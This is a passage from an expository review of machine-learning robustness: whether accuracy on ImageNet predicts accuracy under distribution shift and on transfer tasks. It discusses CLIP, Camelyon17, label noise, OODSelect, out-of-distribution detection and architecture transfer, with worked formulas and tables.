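Wang and colleagues also offer a simplified mathematical model of why contrastive training on captions would not prevent this. There are two classes, and each image has one feature for the animal and one for the background. The animal feature has strength 1 and scatter σ, while the background feature has strength μ and scatter τ. In a share p of the training images, the background is the usual one for the class. If p is close to 1 and μ is large enough, CLIP's error rate on images with the wrong background is at least about 1 − Φ(k), where Φ is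 the function behind the probit scale and

k = (σ² + 2 − 2μp) / √((1 + σ²)²σ² + (2μp − 1)²τ²)

With σ = 1, τ = 0.5, μ = 2 and p ≈ 1, k is −1/2.5 = −0.4, so CLIP misclassifies at least 66% of these images. With the usual background, the same model gets about 98% right. In an experiment with coloured backgrounds, fine-tuning with CLIP's objective was no more robust than ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding about captions.

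CounterAnimal is biased against CLIP, much as ImageNet-A is biased against ResNet-50. The CLIP model used to select the photographs has the largest drop, at 30.2 points. Wang and colleagues introduced this bias deliberately, to offset the opposite bias in tests built around ImageNet. The result shows that CLIP has weaknesses of its own that tests designed for ImageNet models can miss, but not that ImageNet models rely less on backgrounds in general.

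Later work also questions whether backgrounds cause the drops. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the drops mainly to differences in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar animals. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) separated objects from their backgrounds, and the gaps for two strong CLIP models stayed at around 10% and 6%. In *From What to How* (2025), CLIP was less affected than linear classifiers by spurious correlations, but much more affected by ambiguous class names (a crane can be a bird or a machine) and by text inside images.

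The ranking of models can change even when the test set wasn't designed to target one of them. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 classifiers on generated images with 14 kinds of change in style or weather, such as increasingly heavy snow. The ranking depended on both the kind of change and its severity.

### What each side can still maintain

The best evidence that CLIP's advantage is robustness comes from photographs. On ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, CLIP still has an advantage when its training data excludes drawings and close matches to the test images, and no one in this dispute has traced that advantage to particular training images. Those who see the advantage as robustness can also argue that learning from varied data is a legitimate way to become robust, since people learn to understand drawings by seeing drawings.

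The best evidence that familiarity explains CLIP's advantage comes from renditions, where the advantage depends largely on having renditions in the training data. Proponents of this explanation can also argue that effective robustness was designed for models with the same training data, and that comparing CLIP with an ImageNet model measures the difference between their datasets at least as much as the difference between their training methods.

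For someone choosing a model to use on images that are common on the web, it hardly matters whether CLIP does well because it is robust or because it was trained on similar ones. The distinction matters more for images that are rare on the web, because CLIP's scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are weak evidence that it will do well on them.

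## Shifts on which accuracy gains do not carry over, or reverse

In nearly all the trends covered so far, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy. On some shifts, though, OOD accuracy stays flat as ID accuracy rises, and on others it falls.

### Tumour slides from a new hospital

Camelyon17 is a dataset of small patches from microscope images of breast cancer tissue. The task is to detect whether each patch contains any tumour. Researchers train a model on slides from some hospitals and test it on slides from another, which stains and scans tissue differently.

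Miller and colleagues found a linear relation between accuracy on familiar and new data on many other datasets, but not on this one. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation remained when they averaged each model over ten training runs. Starting from ImageNet weights did not strengthen the relation between the two accuracies. Strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

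Part of the reason may be that patches from one slide look alike. If a model gets one patch wrong, it probably gets its neighbours wrong too, so a test set of many thousands of patches may contain far fewer independent cases. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, by filling a test set with altered copies of a few originals. OOD accuracy then varied more, and much more than when they filled the training set the same way.

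### How a gain can become a loss

Noisy scores can hide a rising trend but can't reverse it. A falling trend requires a feature that improves accuracy on familiar images and lowers it on new ones.

Take an invented task of telling cows from camels with two measurements, one of the animal and one of the background. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The animal measurement averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels. In the training images the background measurement does the same, because cows stand on grass and camels on sand. In the new images the link is reversed and weaker, with averages of −0.5 for cows and 0.5 for camels. A classifier that adds the animal measurement to w times the background measurement has

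probit(ID accuracy) = (1 + w) / √(1 + w²)

probit(OOD accuracy) = (1 − 0.5w) / √(1 + w²)

The last row of the table adds a better network, whose animal measurement averages 1.5 instead of 1.

| Strength of the animal signal | Weight on the background (w) | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 91.0 | 74.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 92.1 | 63.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 96.3 | 86.8 |

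Across the first three rows, ID accuracy rises by 8 points while OOD accuracy falls by 20. From the second row to the fourth, both rise. The shift is the same in every row, so the direction of the trend depends on whether the models differ in how well they recognize the animal or in how much they rely on the background.

### Falling trends in real data

Teney, Lin and colleagues argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023) that earlier studies missed cases where accuracy on shifted data falls as in-distribution accuracy rises, because they compared too narrow a set of models. Those studies mostly varied the network design, and different designs often learn similar features.

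Their main experiment uses Camelyon17. They took ten copies of one network, which the dataset's makers had trained from different random starting points, and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data. This produced 1,000 models. Among models retrained from the same copy, those with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy for nearly every copy, although the range of ID accuracy was narrow.

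To widen the range, they trained 24 last layers at a time and penalised them for relying on the same features:

total loss = classification loss + λ × (sum of g_i · g_j over all pairs of classifiers)

Here g_i is the gradient of classifier i's top score, which lists how strongly each feature affects that score. λ sets the weight of the penalty. If two classifiers respond to the same features, g_i · g_j is large. The resulting models covered a much wider range of accuracies. As ID accuracy increased, OOD accuracy rose and then fell.

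Teney and colleagues then showed how easily a study can miss these falling trends. They put all ten copies in one plot and kept only the models trained for ten passes. The falling trends disappeared, leaving a vertical strip of models with nearly the same ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracies. Wenzel and colleagues (2022) had found similar strips in an earlier study of many datasets, and reported no falling trends.

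The wide range comes from models that nobody would normally deploy, since the penalty pushes some of them away from the best features for the familiar hospitals. These models show that a trade-off is possible on this dataset. The 1,000 ordinary models are better evidence of how finished models usually compare, but they differ only in their last layer.

Teney and colleagues also found falling trends on four of five other datasets, using standard training methods and no penalty. In one, a language model sorts research abstracts into 172 fields, and the test abstracts come from a different period. Another is Waterbirds, where the usual background for each kind of bird is reversed between training and testing. A falling trend is less surprising there, because the dataset's makers built in the reversal and the OOD score counts only the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

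Many studies of distribution shift choose models by in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Where accuracy under the shift falls as ID accuracy rises, this discards the models that do best under the shift, and researchers who select models this way cannot discover the mistake.

Teney and colleagues suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift:

| Shift, from mild to severe | Typical pattern | Example |
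|---|---|---|
| Mild | Rising line | ImageNet to ImageNetV2 |
| Larger | Vertical strip or no clear trend | Sketches to photographs |
| Larger still | Falling line | Camelyon17 |
| Extreme | Flat line at low accuracy | Infographics to quick drawings |

They call this ordering informal, and it holds only if "size" means how much the useful features change. Standard models lose some 40 points of accuracy on ObjectNet, yet their results still lie close to a rising line when plotted against ImageNet accuracy. They also concede that it is hard to estimate how common falling trends are.

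### Wrong labels that a model memorises

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that three conditions together can make accuracy under a shift fall as accuracy on the original distribution rises: the training data contains wrong labels, it has many nuisance features (features irrelevant to the task), and the model fits it perfectly, including the wrong labels. A feature that misleads under the shift does not always produce this trend.

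They demonstrate this with coloured handwritten digits, where the task is to say whether a digit is below five. They flip a share of the training labels at random and colour the digits so that colour partly correlates with the label. They then train a small network until it fits every training label, including the wrong ones. The OOD test set has correct labels and a weaker correlation between colour and label. Networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when few training labels were flipped, but lower OOD accuracy when many were.

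In a second experiment, Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned more than 400 networks to classify satellite images, using training data in which the region of the world correlated with the label. With clean labels, networks that were more accurate on ordinary test images also tended to be more accurate under the shift. When the researchers added label noise with a probability of 0.5 and let the networks fit it completely, this trend reversed. When the networks saw the same noisy labels but did not fit them all, because training stopped early or the network was too small, the trend was positive again, though less clearly. The correlation between region and label was therefore not enough by itself to reverse the trend.

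This happens because useful features cannot predict a wrong label. If a clear 3 is labelled "five or above", its shape indicates the opposite, so a network can fit the label only by using something else about that image, such as its colour or a few stray pixels. Each memorised error adds weight to such features. They do little harm on familiar images, where their effects tend to cancel out, but a shift can push many of them in the same direction, so their effects add up.

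Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier uses m nuisance features, with weights between τ and M in size. The shift moves these features against the classifier's weights by γ on average, with random variation of at most about σ in each feature. Let C be the largest score the classifier gives to any image it places in the positive class. If C is no more than τγm, the chance that the shift flips its answer on such an image is at least

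1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²)

With τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 1, the guaranteed minimum chance is 0 for 20 nuisance features, 71% for 40 and over 99.9% for 100. Each feature has a tiny weight, but as features are added, their combined effect grows faster than the random variation.

More training data may not help, because a larger dataset with the same rate of wrong labels contains more of them for the model to memorise. In a simulation with 1 useful feature, 299 nuisance features and noisy labels, in-distribution accuracy rose with the size of the training set while out-of-distribution accuracy fell. The relationship between the two accuracies was negative when the shift pointed almost directly against the classifier's weights, and gradually became positive as the shift approached a right angle to them.

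ImageNet probably meets at least one of these conditions, since many of its validation labels are wrong and its training labels came from a similar process. Yet models' accuracy on ImageNetV2 rises with their accuracy on ImageNet, so wrong labels alone do not reverse the trend. The features that models use to memorise wrong labels may not change between ImageNet and ImageNetV2.

### What a benchmark with a rising line leaves untested

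Many training methods aim to stop models from relying on spurious correlations. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared such methods on seven datasets and found that ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training data, did as well as the best of them. One reading is that spurious correlations do little harm in practice, which seems consistent with the rising lines.

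Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite conclusion in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that the benchmarks are "misspecified", meaning that their shifts do not change the spurious correlations in a way that hurts models, so a model can use every shortcut in the training data and still do well on the test.

They derive the conditions under which a shift does reveal reliance on spurious features. According to an earlier workshop paper from the same project, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one condition is that the spurious correlation reverses on the new data or becomes weak enough relative to the noise.

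The cows and camels example shows how weak is "weak enough". Suppose one classifier ignores the background (w = 0) and another gives it the same weight as the animal (w = 1). If the background signal has strength b in the new images, their probit accuracies there are 1 and (1 + b)/√2, so relying on the background hurts only if b is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. If b falls from 1 to 0.6, the classifier that uses the background is still more accurate, at 87.1% against 84.1%. If b falls to 0.2, it is less accurate, at 80.2% against 84.1%.

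Salaudeen and colleagues prove that if a benchmark meets their conditions for testing spurious correlations, accuracy on the shifted data cannot rise strongly with accuracy on the original data. A benchmark that shows this pattern therefore fails to test for spurious correlations. A benchmark without it may also fail, because scores can scatter for other reasons, such as the near-duplicate patches in Camelyon17. Most of the widely used datasets they examined still showed accuracy rising on both. They recommend looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation in the data.

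Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was trained to find collapsed lungs in X-rays and learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. The model appears highly accurate if patients in the test images also have tubes, but it fails on the patients who need it most, those whose doctors have not yet spotted the problem.

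One could reasonably reply that correlations that persist across many naturally collected datasets may not be spurious for most purposes, and that the benchmarks may correctly reflect the shifts models usually meet. If so, the tendency of accuracy on these benchmarks to rise with ImageNet accuracy is useful to someone who wants to predict how a model will do on average on next year's photographs.

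Both positions can be right, because they concern different uses of a benchmark. ImageNetV2 is a good test of whether progress on ImageNet carries over to similar photographs, but a poor test of methods meant to remove shortcuts, since the shortcuts probably still work there. This may partly explain why Taori and colleagues found that most techniques gave so little effective robustness on new photographs. CounterAnimal, for which researchers chose backgrounds on which a CLIP model fails, is closer to the kind of test Salaudeen and colleagues want.

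### Searching for images on which better models do worse

Even when better models are more accurate on average across all test images, they could still do worse on some of them. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding such images.

It starts with a large and varied collection of models, between 710 and 4,200 for each dataset, all with the same training data. Each model answers every OOD test image, and the researchers record the results in a matrix with one row per model and one column per image, writing 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here is an invented matrix with three models and eight images:

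| Model | ID accuracy (%) | Images 1 to 6 | Images 7 and 8 | Correct on all eight | Correct on images 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 80 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 90 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 | 6 | 0 |

Over all eight images, the models with higher ID accuracy do better. On images 7 and 8 the order reverses.

With tens of thousands of images, nobody can check every possible subset. OODSelect therefore gives each image j a weight s_j between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weights step by step to make this quantity as small as possible:

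r(ID accuracy, accuracy on the weighted images) + λ × (S − sum of all s_j)²

The first part is the Pearson correlation across models, with accuracies on a probit scale. The second is a penalty that keeps the subset close to a chosen size S. The weights tend to end up near 0 or 1, so they effectively select images.

The researchers divide the models into three groups. They use one to select the images and another to check the settings. They calculate the reported correlations from the third group, which they did not use in the selection.

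Models were trained on four collections of chest X-rays to detect whether a patient had any of a set of conditions, then tested on 71,433 images from a fifth collection. Across all the test images, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86, but on a subset of 55,000 images (77%), it was −0.60.

The trend can fall on 77% of the X-rays and still rise overall if better models gain enough on the other 23%. Ignoring the probit scale, they must gain more than 3.3 points there for each point they lose on the 77%. The strong overall correlation would then come from a minority of the X-rays.

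Other datasets gave smaller subsets. The table shows the largest one on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | What is new in the test data | Test items | Size of subset | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77 |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | Demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | Hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41 |
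| VLCS (everyday objects) | Source of the photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | Hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27 |
| Terra Incognita (wild animals) | Location of the camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25 |
| PACS (objects in several styles) | Sketches instead of photographs and paintings | 3,929 | 250 | 6 |

In PACS, the correlation was 0.81 over all the sketches and already near zero on a subset of 60% of them. It fell to about −0.3 only on a very small subset, so the search does not find large reversals in every dataset.

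Three studies found different results on Camelyon17. Miller and colleagues saw no clear trend, Teney and colleagues saw falling trends among copies of one network, and the 944 models here follow a rising trend when the researchers count all the test patches. The studies used different groups of models, which supports Teney and colleagues' point that the choice of models affects the trend, though some of the hospitals also differed.

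### Whether the search creates the result

A search for reversals among thousands of images will find some by chance, and the main protection against this is to check them on separate test models. If each image had a single difficulty and each model a single skill level, more skilful models would be more likely to classify any given image correctly. Any reversal found in the search would then be due to chance, and among new models, accuracy on those images would rise with skill. When the reversal persists in new models, the assumption of a single difficulty and a single skill level must be wrong for those images.

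The new models could still resemble the old ones, since a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152 make similar mistakes. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the chest X-ray test using different network families for the search and the test, so that ResNets, for example, appeared in only one of the two. The correlation's strength changed, but the conclusion held. Rank correlations gave similar results, so the finding was not due to a few unusual models.

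They also compared OODSelect with other ways of choosing images. Random subsets kept the strong rising trend. The correlation was near zero on the images that most models got wrong, so difficulty alone does not produce a reversal. Picking the test images least like the training images, as measured by CLIP embeddings, did not produce one either. The subsets OODSelect chose at different sizes overlapped more than arbitrary choices would.

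In the X-ray data, 39% of the subset had no finding, compared with 38% of all the test images. This makes another simple explanation unlikely, that better models just report a condition more often. Doing so would make them more accurate on sick patients and less accurate on healthy ones, and the search could then have collected the healthy ones.

These controls make chance an unlikely explanation, but they do not show that spurious correlations are the cause, because wrong test labels could have the same effect. If a drawing of a dog is labelled "horse", a strong model will reliably predict "dog" and be marked wrong, while a weak one will sometimes predict "horse" and be marked right. The check on the most misclassified images doesn't rule this out, because weak models may be marked right on many mislabelled images. Wrong labels could plausibly explain the errors on some of the 250 sketches,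 but they are very unlikely to explain the result on the 55,000 X-rays.

The subsets give only partial clues. In Terra Incognita, the method tended to pick images of animals that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, and to leave out centred animals in daylight. The X-ray subset had a higher share of patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs (68% against 61%). Models that did better overall did worse on these patients. Salaudeen and colleagues also used language and vision models to describe what set the chosen images apart, but the descriptions were unreliable and included "extreme weather conditions" for PACS, where the test images are all sketches.

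Publicity for the work claims more than its results support. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75 percent of new data. Those percentages match the subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. At −0.3, a straight line accounts for only 9% of the variation between models, so the best model overall would usually rank somewhere in the middle on the subset, not last.

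Image–text models such as CLIP showed no reversal. Their zero-shot accuracies on the familiar images and on the selected subsets correlated at 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as robustness, because the models had not trained on the task. Both sets of images may have been new to them, or both may have been in their web training data.

None of the seven test sets is one of ImageNet's own. Nobody has shown in this way that ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet contains a large subset on which better models do worse. Such a subset is probably less likely in ImageNetV2, because model accuracies fall much closer to a line there than on X-rays and sketches, and standard ImageNet models tend to fail on the same images. But average accuracy can follow a line closely even if a small subset behaves differently.

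### Noticing that an image is unfamiliar

A model in use will also receive images that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. It should flag these images instead of confidently assigning them to one of those classes. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, where "out-of-distribution" refers to images from classes the model wasn't trained on, rather than new images of its training classes.

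A detector gives each image a score for how familiar it looks. The simplest detector uses the model's probability for its top class as the score. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

Earlier studies had reported that more accurate models were better at detecting unfamiliar images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested this claim on 56 models that shared a network design (ResNet-50) and training images (ImageNet) and differed only in training method. It combined each model with 21 detectors and tested them on eight sets of unfamiliar images, ranging from animals and objects close to ImageNet's classes to handwritten digits.

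Detection improved with ImageNet accuracy up to the level of the original ResNet-50, then got worse. These are some of the averages in the supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors*:

| Training method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, strongest version | 54.6 | 70.6 |
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 89.1 |
| AugMix (mixes distorted copies of an image) | 77.6 | 89.7 |
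| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 78.6 | 79.7 |
| A1, a modern training recipe | 80.1 | 84.7 |
| A1h, a variant of A1 | 80.2 | 75.7 |
| TorchVision 2, another modern recipe | 80.9 | 74.3 |

The most accurate model, TorchVision 2, scores 4.7 points higher than the original on ImageNet but 14.7 points lower in detection. A1 and A1h differ by 0.01 points in accuracy before rounding, but by 9 points in AUROC.

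Krumpl and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.38 for models up to the original model's accuracy, −0.08 for those above it and 0.04 overall. These figures seem to be calculated from pooled results for individual detectors and test sets, and the differences among those obscure the relation between accuracy and AUROC. If each model's AUROC is averaged first, the rank correlation is about 0.74 for the 29 models below the original's accuracy and −0.58 for the 27 at or above it. Average performance therefore declines much more clearly among the more accurate models than the published −0.08 suggests.

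The likely cause is how modern training recipes improve accuracy. CutMix and the similar MixUp combine two images and their labels, and label smoothing trains the model never to be fully certain. In the four models that Krumpl and colleagues examined closely, these methods moved the embeddings closer together and made the top scores more alike. Familiar and unfamiliar images then overlap more, so a detector that looks for unusually low confidence is less able to tell them apart.

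Some detectors performed much worse with the more accurate models, while GRAM, which also uses the network's earlier layers, performed almost as well. The particular pairing of model and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 10% for the model alone and 7% for the detector alone.

Every model in the comparison is a ResNet-50, so the results show only that training methods that raise accuracy often don't improve detection. More accurate network designs may still be better at detection, since the earlier studies that found a positive relation compared many designs.

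## Transfer to other classification, detection and segmentation tasks

An ImageNet model can classify ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet pictures without further training because it was already trained on the classes. To grade eye disease or outline pedestrians, it must first be trained on labelled examples of that task. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the step from ImageNet scores to other classification problems an extrapolation inference, which needs its own supporting evidence.

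"Better ImageNet models transfer better" can be a claim about weights or about architectures. The claim about weights is that networks that score higher on ImageNet have learned features that are more useful for other tasks. Researchers test this by training a linear probe on the new task or fine-tuning the whole network. The claim about architectures is that designs that score higher on ImageNet also perform better on other tasks when trained on them from random weights.

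### Strong correlations on photographs from the web

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested both claims on the same 16 convolutional networks, whose ImageNet accuracies ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. They used 12 classification datasets covering subjects such as food, birds, cars, textures and scenes. For each network, they averaged the logit of its accuracy across the datasets and compared the result with the logit of its ImageNet accuracy.

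| How they used the network | Correlation with ImageNet (r) |
|---|---|
| Frozen, with a new classifier on its features | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.96 |
| Trained from scratch, all 12 datasets | 0.55 |
| Trained from scratch, 7 datasets with under 10,000 training images | 0.29 |
| Trained from scratch, 5 larger datasets | 0.86 |

The 0.99 correlation depends on Kornblith and colleagues having retrained all 16 networks on ImageNet with the same settings. When they used other researchers' published versions, the correlation for frozen features was low and not statistically significant. The published networks differed in four training choices, including label smoothing and dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training). These choices changed each network's ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, but their effect on frozen features was about as large as the difference between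 the best and worst of the 16 networks. Fine-tuning mostly reversed this harm.

Starting from ImageNet weights improved accuracy less on some datasets than the correlations suggest. Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of 192 combinations of network and dataset, but for Inception v4, one of the best networks, it raised accuracy only from 92.7% to 93.3% on 196 car models and from 88.8% to 89.0% on 100 types of aircraft. ImageNet's training set has more car pictures than the car dataset, but sorts them into only ten classes. Fine-tuning was much faster, taking an average of 26 passes through the data to get close to its best result, compared with 444 for training from scratch.

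### Camera traps, retinas and cassava leaves

All 12 of those datasets came from the web, often through the same search engines and photo sites as ImageNet. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) used six datasets that experts had collected for a practical purpose. The researchers fine-tuned 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 56.5% (AlexNet) to 83.4% on each dataset, and tuned the training settings extensively for every network.

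Across all 19, better ImageNet models did seem to do better. Much of that trend came from the oldest and smallest networks, and it weakened sharply among models above 70% on ImageNet:

| Dataset | Task | r above 70% | Slope above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | Find proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | Name the animal | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | Detect skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.05 |
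| Cassava Leaf Disease | Diagnose a plant disease | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| APTOS 2019 | Grade eye disease from photographs of the retina | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EuroSAT | Identify land use from satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Each slope is the change in a task's metric, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, per point of ImageNet accuracy. Going from 70% to 83% on ImageNet therefore corresponds to a gain of nearly 4 points on proteins, about 1.4 on camera traps and well under 1 on each of the other four tasks.

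The line for EuroSAT is probably flat because the task has no room left for improvement, with most of the networks exceeding 99%. APTOS did have room. Its score measures agreement with doctors' grades, with 1 for a perfect match, and a single network from the winning entry in the original competition reached 0.927. Better training helped a good deal on APTOS, but a better ImageNet architecture did not. More varied training images alone added about 0.03. With larger images and extra data as well, a ResNet-50 reached 0.896 and the deeper ResNet-152 only 0.890.

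The cassava competition gave a similar result. Its winner found that MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, scored 89.4%, compared with 89.5% for EfficientNet-B4 and 88.8% for a vision transformer. Combining several models raised the score to 91.3%.

### Why the two studies disagree

A narrower range of ImageNet accuracy cannot explain why the correlations are lower in the later study. Its models above 70% span about 13 points of ImageNet accuracy, compared with 9 in the earlier study, so its correlations should if anything be higher.

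Part of the difference comes from how the studies calculated r. Averaging a network's results over 12 datasets cancels much of the scatter on each. If that scatter were independent and equally large on every dataset, a correlation of 0.96 with the average would correspond to only about 0.7 on a single dataset. Some of the practical datasets also have small test sets. APTOS, for example, has 732 test images, too few to detect a gain of a fraction of a point.

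But 0.7 is still far above most of the figures in the table, and Fang and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. They repeated the earlier experiment on CIFAR-10 with their own procedure and again found a strong correlation, so their method was not the cause. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so having few classes doesn't by itself remove the trend. The training sets in the two studies were similar in size, and the number of weights in a network predicted its results no better than ImageNet accuracy did.

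They conclude that the source of the images matters. By FID, the practical datasets are further from ImageNet than the web datasets. This explanation fits the overall pattern but not every dataset. Microscope images of proteins look nothing like ImageNet and have the steepest slope, while the cassava leaf images are ordinary photographs and have a slope near zero.

Class overlap with ImageNet may be another part of the answer. Girish, Dey and colleagues (2022), in *One Network Doesn't Rule Them All*, trained 116 variants of two network designs on ImageNet without labels, then fitted a linear classifier for each of 11 datasets. Among the 69 ResNet variants, the rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.80 on CIFAR-100, where about 90 of the classes match or contain ImageNet classes, and 0.77 on dog breeds. It was 0.35 on flowers, −0.24 on aircraft and −0.29 on cars. The car and aircraft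 pictures are also web photographs, so using images from the web does not guarantee a positive trend. Because these networks all belonged to one family and trained for only 100 passes, the results are stronger evidence about variants of a design than about the gap between old and new designs.

Fang and colleagues predicted a network's score on each of six practical datasets from its ImageNet accuracy and its average score on the other five. The average added significant information on every dataset except EuroSAT. Models that do well on some of these tasks therefore tend to do well on others, for reasons that ImageNet accuracy does not capture.

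### Architectures trained from scratch

Fine-tuned networks retain what they learned from ImageNet, which can make ImageNet look like a better guide to architecture than it is. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann, 2021) removes that influence by training every network from scratch. It samples 500 convolutional networks at random from a large family of designs that need similar amounts of computation, and trains each one on ImageNet and on eight other datasets. The table gives the rank correlation between the networks' results on each dataset and their results on ImageNet. The last column replaces ImageNet with a version reduced to about as many classes as the dataset being compared.

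| Dataset | Classes | Full ImageNet | ImageNet with fewer classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| MLC2008 (coral reefs) | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Concrete (cracks) | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Natural (types of scene) | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Powerline | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

On Concrete, every network makes almost no errors, so there is little difference between them to predict. For Powerline, Natural and CIFAR-10, Tuggener and colleagues conclude that choosing an architecture by its ImageNet score is worse than choosing at random.

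Reducing the number of ImageNet classes raised the average correlation from 0.19 to 0.51. Removing classes also removes images, so the researchers made another version with all 1,000 classes but only ten images in each. This raised the correlation much less, so most of the improvement came from having fewer classes, and a network that is good at distinguishing 1,000 classes may not be good at distinguishing two.

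Depth explains some of the reversals. On Powerline and Natural, deeper networks did worse even on the training images, where overfitting would have made them do better. More likely, the plain training procedure did not suit deep networks on these datasets, although training the five best and five worst networks for five times as long changed their order very little.

When Tuggener and colleagues started from ImageNet weights instead, the correlations rose most on datasets where those weights reduced errors a lot. On Natural, for example, the correlation with ImageNet became much stronger. This helps explain why the correlation in the 2018 study was 0.96 after fine-tuning but only 0.55 from scratch.

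Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, asked whether the field would have preferred the same designs if it had spent the 2010s on a different benchmark. They built a dataset that matches ImageNet's scale, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, but has little else in common with it. None of the classes overlap with ImageNet's. A program picked the images from the web by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels. The two datasets look so different that a network trained to tell them apart identifies an image's source with 97% accuracy.

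They then trained nine landmark architectures on it from scratch. From best to worst, these were EfficientNetV2, ConvNeXt, a vision transformer, ResNet-152, Inception v3, DenseNet-161, MobileNetV3, VGG-19 and AlexNet. This was exactly their order on ImageNet, a match that a random ordering would produce with a probability of 1 in 362,880.

AlexNet's accuracy was about 40%, compared with 57% on ImageNet, and EfficientNetV2's was about 60%, compared with 85%. But the relative gains were similar, with EfficientNetV2 about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. When Salaudeen and Hardt divided every model's accuracy by AlexNet's and fitted a line relating the two datasets, the slope was 1.01 and r was 0.99.

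The researchers gave each architecture the same tuning budget and fixed the rules in advance to avoid steering the results towards the order they already knew. But they started from the training settings published for each model on ImageNet. AlexNet's settings specify 90 passes through the data, while ConvNeXt's specify 600 and include several ways of mixing and altering images. The results therefore apply to the architectures combined with the training methods that came with them.

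*ImageNot* and the study of 500 networks conflict less than they seem to. The nine landmark networks span 28 points of ImageNet accuracy and differ greatly in size and training, while the 500 random networks share one computing budget and one simple training procedure. *ImageNot* also keeps ImageNet's thousand classes, and the random networks' accuracy closely tracked their ImageNet accuracy on the one dataset with hundreds of classes. ImageNet accuracy therefore seems to identify large design advances that carry over to other big, varied datasets, but it is a poor guide to the design details of a small network for a narrow task such as detecting power lines.

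Training on ImageNet still produces better weights than training on ImageNot. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, accuracy correlated with accuracy on the original benchmark at 0.95 for ImageNet models and 0.83 for ImageNot models. ImageNet models were also notably more accurate when only the last layer was retrained.

### The best classifier can be the worst at segmentation

Detection puts a named box around each object, while segmentation labels every pixel. GeneCIS contrasts its own benchmark with these tasks because performance on them is commonly thought to follow ImageNet accuracy. Results from older networks give this belief some support. Kornblith and colleagues cite earlier work in which more accurate classifiers made better detectors, although the choice of network mattered less than other choices in building the detector.

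On the related task of predicting where people will look in a picture, *DeepGaze IIE* (2021) reports that results improved with ImageNet accuracy from AlexNet to ResNet-50, improved more slowly up to DenseNet-201, and got worse after that.

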